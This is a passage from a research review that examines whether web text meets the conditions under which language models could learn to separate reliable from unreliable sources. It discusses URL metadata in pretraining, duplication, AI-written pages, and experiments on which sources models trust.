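| Krestnikov, random errors | The model could not predict the wrong solutions | The preference disappears for the main coherent rules |

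Of the four designs, the arithmetic corpus of Joshi and colleagues is the closest to a mixture of author types. The results show that next-word training can separate such types when their members behave alike across subjects. The researchers supplied the names "truthful" and "untruthful" themselves. In the other three designs, training could favor the truth because the researchers had repeated it more often, made it agree with other documents, or set it against errors that had no pattern.

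An unsupervised probe may find the resulting separation in a model's activations, but it cannot create a difference that the training text lacked. A coherent false system has an advantage when it is also common in the text. Krestnikov's smallest models ranked the false solution above the correct one for 72 percent of problems when a coherent false rule produced 60 percent of the solutions in the corpus, and for 90 percent of problems when it produced 80 percent. Each problem here had only one possible false solution, so dividing probability among different errors cannot explain the result.

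## Which conditions real web text meets

In the experiments on next-word training, researchers chose how many claims each author made, how the errors were distributed and how often sources agreed. Nobody controls these things on the web, so researchers have to measure whether ordinary text meets the conditions used in the theorems and experiments.

### Several statements by one author

To separate types, a reader has to trace several statements to the same author. Many web pages have a byline and all have a URL, but developers normally discard this information. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025) lists the source, the author's identity and the date among the details that ordinary pretraining leaves out. So a byline reaches the model only if it is in the page's main text.

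A single page seldom contains enough claims to make up for this. He and Govindan (2026), in *DeGenTWeb*, sampled about 50 million archived pages and found at least 200 tokens of English text, or roughly 150 words, on only 32 percent of them. (The archive misses text that loads after a page opens, so the true share is somewhat higher.)

Grouping by site provides more text. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that about 70 percent of pages with substantial text are on the least-linked 99 percent of domains. The median domain in that group has between 9 and 28 pages. That could be enough statements for the theorems, since 21 yes/no answers per author can separate a thousand types, but the sites would all have to answer the same 21 questions.

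Developers also lose some of the grouping when they prepare text for training. Models read sequences of a fixed length, which was 4,096 tokens, or about 3,000 words, in Fan and colleagues' experiments. Developers split longer documents into several sequences and pack short ones together. A model reading the second half of a long report can't see the author's name or earlier claims, and in a packed sequence it may see claims by unrelated authors side by side. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, prevented the second problem by stopping their models from using one document to predict the next. They also started every sequence with a new document, which meant throwing some text away. Both changes improved the models' scores.

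Style can partly replace a missing name. *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi et al., 2025) trained probes on a language model's activations to identify which of 13 authors had written a *Guardian* article, after the model had read at most 100 tokens. Probes on the later layers identified the author of every test article. There were only 13 candidates, and subject matter may have helped as much as style. But Claude Fable 5.2 could also name a majority of prolific Reddit users from a single comment, so text by people who write a lot seems to keep much of the information needed to group it by author, even without a name.

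### Adding web addresses to the training text

Developers could also keep each document's web address. In 2024, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models on artificial data that mixed useful documents with junk. According to Fan and colleagues, adding a special token to the more credible documents helped the models learn. Allen-Zhu and Li suggested that adding a domain name such as wikipedia.org to every real document would have a similar effect.

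Gao and colleagues tested this on real web text. They put the domain name before each document for the first 90 percent of training and left it out for the last 10 percent, so that the model would also work without it. The model had to predict the document but not the domain name. With 1.6 billion parameters and 160 billion tokens of text, it averaged 56.7 percent on ten benchmarks, compared with 55.7 percent for an ordinary model trained on the same amount. An ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to match it, so adding domain names reduced the data needed by a third.

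Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi found a larger saving of 40 percent with full addresses. Their model matched an ordinary one trained on 100 billion tokens after 60 billion. The advantage appeared only when five worked examples preceded each test question; without examples, the final averages were 46.9 and 46.7 percent. They also failed to reproduce the benchmark gains from Gao and colleagues' training schedule, perhaps because they used different data and tests.

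These savings sound larger than the score improvements behind them, because scores rise slowly as data grows. The table shows average scores from *Beyond URLs* on nine benchmarks after training on 100 billion tokens.

| Information placed before each document | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7% |
| Full web address | 47.7% |
| Quality score with three levels | 46.6% |
| Quality score at least ten times finer | 47.3% |
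| Topic and format, from a fixed list | 46.7% |
| Topic and format, freely described | 47.3% |

The quality scores estimate how educational a document is, based on ratings by a Llama 3 model, so they do not measure accuracy.

A model can benefit from addresses without learning which sites are reliable. Gao and colleagues also replaced the addresses with meaningless codes, and concluded that an address mainly serves to group documents by source. A code hides the words in the address but still lets the model learn what each site's text is like, which could include how often it is right. The result is compatible with the model learning reliability, but isn't evidence that it does. An address can also reveal what a page is about, because its last part often summarizes the page. *Beyond URLs* suggests that this is why training loss falls faster with full addresses.

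Gao and colleagues also tried putting a web address before each test question. Their model answered 54.7 percent of a set of common-sense questions correctly with no address, 60.9 percent with the address of Fact Monster, a trivia site, and 53.6 percent with the address of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. The model evidently adjusts its answers to the supposed source. But invented addresses such as factquizmaster.com also raised scores. The model cannot have learned how accurate a nonexistent site is, so it must have relied on the words in the name, which suggest a text of questions and correct answers.

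On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, the model trained with addresses scored 38.5 percent and the ordinary model scored 35.2 percent. When trained on 240 billion tokens, the ordinary model reached 37.8 percent, so most of the gain could come from learning more facts rather than learning whom to believe. Each figure comes from a single training run.

### Whether falsehoods occur together

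Next-word training rewards a model for tracking truthfulness only if one false statement makes another more likely. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* includes a measurement of this in real text. Ravfogel and colleagues used MAVEN-FACT, a dataset in which each mention of an event has a label for whether the event happened. They kept the 71,274 mentions with a "certain" label, from 2,913 documents, and found the following:

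| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Mentions labeled certainly false | 2.09% |
| Pairs from one document with both labeled certainly false | 0.090% |
| The same, if the labels were unrelated | 0.044% |
| Variation between documents beyond what chance would produce | 23% |

Ravfogel and colleagues conclude that false assertions tend to cluster in the same article, but they measured clustering among reports of things that did not happen. The label they used comes from *MAVEN-FACT* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2024), which defines it as an event that certainly did not happen and told annotators to judge from the text alone. In one of its examples, a driver brakes but is "unable to stop in time". The word "stop" gets the label because the driver did not stop, although the sentence may well be true. An article about a failed rescue would contain several such reports without making a false claim.

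Other features of the dataset make it a poor test of the idea. *MAVEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) took the documents from the introductions of Wikipedia articles about major events, a third of them military conflicts. Ravfogel and colleagues incorrectly describe the documents as news articles. Many people edit such Wikipedia articles, so even correct truth labels would not show whether one author's errors cluster. The annotation rules also connect labels within a document. If an event did not happen, its preconditions get the same label, which could produce some clustering on its own.

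The effect is small in any case. If one mention is labeled false, the chance that another in the same document is also labeled false rises from 2.1 to 4.3 percent. Knowing the first label reduces uncertainty about the second by about 0.0003 bits. In Ravfogel and colleagues' artificial corpus, where each sequence is true or corrupted as a whole, the reduction could be up to 0.15 bits with the same share of false sequences, about 500 times as much. A model could benefit from the smaller reduction many times in a long document, but the artificial experiments do not show that it would learn such a weak pattern.

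The behavior of trained models is better evidence. Llama 3 has lower confidence in correct endings after false statements, which would be surprising if falsehoods were scattered at random through its training text. However, that test covered only statements about languages. Measuring the distribution of falsehoods directly would require claims that are checked for truth and grouped by author, and MAVEN-FACT has neither the checks nor the grouping.

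### Copies

Agreement between sources is good evidence of accuracy only if the sources err independently. Copying violates this condition. Developers of language models remove duplicates before training, so they have measured how much web text is duplicated.

To train an open language model, *Olmo 3* (2025) started with 38.7 billion web documents. It removed 67 percent as exact copies, then 23 percent of the rest as near copies. A final step, which targeted repeated passages, left 9.7 billion documents, a quarter of the original number. *K2-V2* (2025) found a much smaller share of exact copies, about 17 percent, in a collection that combined curated texts with 99 snapshots from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026) combined several existing datasets and removed 11.6 percent of the tokens, mostly overlap between datasets derived from Common Crawl.

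None of these figures directly measures how often one source copies another. If Common Crawl archives an unchanged page ten times, nine of those versions are duplicates even though nobody copied anything. The figures also depend on what earlier steps removed. But they show that the number of times a claim appears in raw web data is a poor measure of how many independent sources are behind it.

Removing duplicates corrects much of this double counting but can create new errors. The K2-V2 developers preferred newer versions of a document to older ones, so a reprint could replace the original and count toward the wrong site's record. The MobileLLM-R2 developers also removed documents with very similar meanings, which could delete independent reports of the same event. Removing duplicates can also miss copies that someone has reworded enough. If 1,000 sites publish the same invented claim, 900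 of them word for word and 100 in their own words, removing exact copies still leaves 101 apparent sources.

### Machine-written pages

Language models make it easy to rewrite text, and their output is now common on the web. Visokay and colleagues analyzed 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots and corrected for errors made by AI-detection software. They estimate that 24 percent of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited, compared with almost none before 2022. Since January 2025, the share has risen by about 8 percentage points a year.

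AI text is less common on prominent sites. Its share was 11.6 percent on the few hundred most central domains, which include the Internet Archive and the European Union's site, and 27.5 percent on the least central. Government and university pages also had less AI text than commercial ones. Visokay and colleagues cite an audit of 1,500 American newspapers that found AI use in about 9 percent of articles from the summer of 2025, mostly at small local outlets.

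He and Govindan found that sites made up mostly of machine-written prose accounted for 20.9 percent of the sites in their sample that Common Crawl archived between January and July 2026, up from 2 percent in late 2022. Such sites also accounted for 13.6 percent of the sites in Bing's results for how-to questions in 2025. The method wrongly flagged about 0.1 percent of human-written sites in tests, but it often misses text by the newest models, so the true shares are probably higher. Many of the machine-written sites have the same owner, and they sell goods and services more often than other sites do.

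AI text violates independence even if it is as accurate as human text, because pages by the same model tend to share its mistakes. Suppose 100 pages answer a yes/no question. People wrote 76 of them and are each right 60 percent of the time, independently. The other 24 repeat one model's answer. The human pages supply about 46 correct answers and 30 wrong ones. If the model is right, 70 pages are right. If the model is wrong, 54 pages are wrong and the majority misleads the reader. (This overstates the current problem, because the 24 percent includes pages where a person made the claims and a model only improved the wording.)

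Methods for documents that mix several authors often need some documents that come from a single type of author. The same figures suggest that web text meets this condition for human and machine writing, since about three quarters of pages contain no AI text and a fifth of sites are almost entirely machine-written. Such a method might be able to separate the two. The figures do not show whether there are enough documents written only by reliable authors, or only by unreliable ones.

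### How often sources answer the same question

An observer can compare two sources only on questions that both answer. Li, Dong and colleagues (2015), in *Truth Finding on the Deep Web*, measured this overlap using data collected in 2011 from 55 stock websites and 38 flight websites. The average stock item, such as one company's opening price on one day, appeared on 66 percent of the stock sites. The average flight item appeared on 32 percent of the flight sites, because airlines and airports list only their own flights.

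The simplest accuracy estimate needs three sources that answer the same questions. If each stock site covered a random 66 percent of the items, three sites would have 29 percent (0.66³) in common, about 4,600 of the 16,000 items for one day. Three flight sites would likewise share 3.3 percent, about 240 of 7,200. Three sources that each answered a random 1 percent of a million questions would share only about one question.

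Even the stock figures cover only unusually popular information. Li and colleagues found 153 kinds of stock data, more than 86 percent of which appeared on less than a quarter of the sites, and studied 16 that many sites provide. Ordinary text probably overlaps much less. For example, Visokay and colleagues' sample includes the sites of a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville, which are unlikely to answer many of the same questions. Overlap is greater on subjects that many people discuss, such as vaccines, but people also copy each other more on those subjects.

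### Everyday facts

The sites gave conflicting values for 70 percent of items in the stock and flight data, which should be an easy case because the questions have definite answers and mistakes can cost people money. Most sites agreed on the correct value for only 70 percent of items, and for more than 10 percent the correct value was not more common than the alternatives.

Methods that weight sources by their accuracy still found the correct value for 96 percent of items on average. No single method was consistently the best, and wrong information about accuracy or copying could make the results worse. So on everyday facts, sources seem accurate enough for agreement to be useful. However, the reference answers for stocks came from a vote among five well-known financial sites, so any error that most of those sites shared would have counted as correct.

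Nearly half of the conflicts came from ambiguity, such as sites defining a term differently, and about 20 percent came from outdated data. Only 30 percent seemed to be plain mistakes. Errors from ambiguity and outdated data cluster, because sites that use the same definition or the same old value will give the same wrong answer. Questions with many possible answers therefore offer less protection than the theory of scattered errors predicts, even when the answers are numbers.

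### Contested and specialist claims

Accuracy on contested claims is much harder to measure because someone first has to establish the correct answers. Results for stock prices are no substitute, since people who publish stock prices have little reason to prefer one closing price over another, while an author may have political, religious or financial reasons to prefer one answer about a vaccine or a war.

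Informed writers may be a majority or a minority on specialist topics, depending on who else writes about them. Hardly anyone but metallurgists writes about the melting point of an unusual alloy, so most published answers are probably informed. Many people without medical training write about diets and cancer treatments, and they may greatly outnumber the doctors. Most experts can also be wrong, as when art professionals undervalued expensive works in Prelec and colleagues' study, but we can't infer from that example how often this happens in web text.

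### Which sources models prefer

Models trained on this text may still have learned something about which sources to trust. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each model saw two tables that disagreed about one detail of an invented person, place or organization, such as where an organization has its headquarters. Each table named an invented source, such as a government registry, a local newspaper or a social media user. The researchers measured how much naming the sources changed the probability the model gave each answer.

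The models generally favored government sources over newspapers, and newspapers over individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. The models also favored newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers.

Repetition could reverse these preferences. When the table from a social media user appeared twice and the government table once, all the models favored the social media user's answer, with an average shift of 30 percentage points. The shift was 34 points when the two identical tables named different users, but only 6 points when both users' names appeared above a single table. The models therefore responded much more to repeated text than to the number of sources behind it, which is the opposite of what copy detection tries to achieve. Schuster and colleagues regard this as a serious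 vulnerability to disinformation. Instructing the models to ignore simple repetition usually did not restore the original ranking. Training one small model further and instructing it to consider the sources' credibility reduced the effect by up to 79 percent.

Liao and Cao (2026), in *Brand-as-Memory*, tested models that read both images and text on real news outlets. They took screenshots of six neutral articles, changed only the outlet's name at the top, and asked a model with 7 billion parameters whether this was a credible, trustworthy news source. The odds of "yes" over "no" ranged from about 560 to 1 for *The New York Times* to about 1 to 100 for the *National Enquirer*, a difference of 10.91 in log-odds. The ranking of the outlets correlated at 0.88 with ratings by Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that grades news sources, but this estimate is very uncertain because there were only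 eight outlets (95 percent interval 0.26 to 1).

Liao and Cao also varied the evidence in the articles, so that some versions named their sources and cited public records while others relied on anonymous sources and sensational wording. The outlet's name affected the model's answer about 1.8 times as much as the evidence did. But the question was about the news source, and a careful human reader would also answer it mostly from the name. When they asked whether the article cited specific sources, the model's answer depended on the text and hardly at all on the outlet. Telling the model to judge by the evidence also removed most of the outlet's influence. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the model has learned the outlets' reputations than that it cannot assess an article.

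### Reputation or track record

Neither experiment shows how the models acquired these preferences. A model could learn that the *National Enquirer* is unreliable by comparing its stories with other texts, or by reading that it is unreliable. The web contains many such judgments, including the ratings that Liao and Cao used for comparison. Schuster and colleagues assume that models absorb human views about credibility from their training data. Because their sources were invented, the models could not have relied on knowledge of particular outlets, but they could have relied on general opinions about governments and newspapers. All 13 models had also been trained further to follow instructions, which may have added other preferences.

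Liao and Cao's model gave odds of about 4 to 1 that the *Daily Mail* was credible, although Media Bias/Fact Check gives it a low rating. It also placed the *Daily Mail* above the *Daily Mirror*, the reverse of the website's order. So the model did not simply reproduce this one set of ratings. It may have learned from other ratings, or the *Daily Mail*'s popularity may have influenced it, since the models in the other experiment favored widely read sources.

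The distinction matters most for sources that nobody has rated. A model that can evaluate track records could recognize an accurate but obscure blog as trustworthy, whereas one that relies only on reputations could not. Ratings are also claims, and their reliability depends on the people who make them.

### The conditions and the evidence

| Condition | What it secures | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
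| Readers can trace several statements to one author | Separating the types | Developers usually discard names and addresses, but models can recognize many prolific authors | Partly met |
| Some documents come from a single type | Separating types in mixed documents | Many pages contain no AI text and many sites contain little else, but there is no similar evidence for reliable authors | Unknown for reliability |
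| Falsehoods by one author occur together | A reward for tracking truthfulness in next-word training | MAVEN-FACT does not measure false claims, but models do react to false context | Plausible but not measured |
| Sources err independently | Estimating accuracy from agreement | 67% of documents in one web collection were exact duplicates, and 24% of pages contain AI text | Not met |
| Sources answer the same questions | Comparing sources | The average item appeared on 66% of stock sites and 32% of flight sites | Met for some popular facts, doubtful elsewhere |
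| Errors scatter over many answers | Finding the truth when most sources are wrong | About 70% of conflicts in stock and flight data came from ambiguity or outdated values | Often not met |
| Sources are better than chance | Excluding the reversed solution | Weighted voting found 96% of correct stock and flight values, but contested claims lack comparable data | Met for everyday facts, unknown for contested claims |
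| At least one known source is better than chance | Excluding the reversed solution without trusting most sources | Professional ratings cover well-known outlets, and one model's ranking largely matches them | Met where the raters are right |
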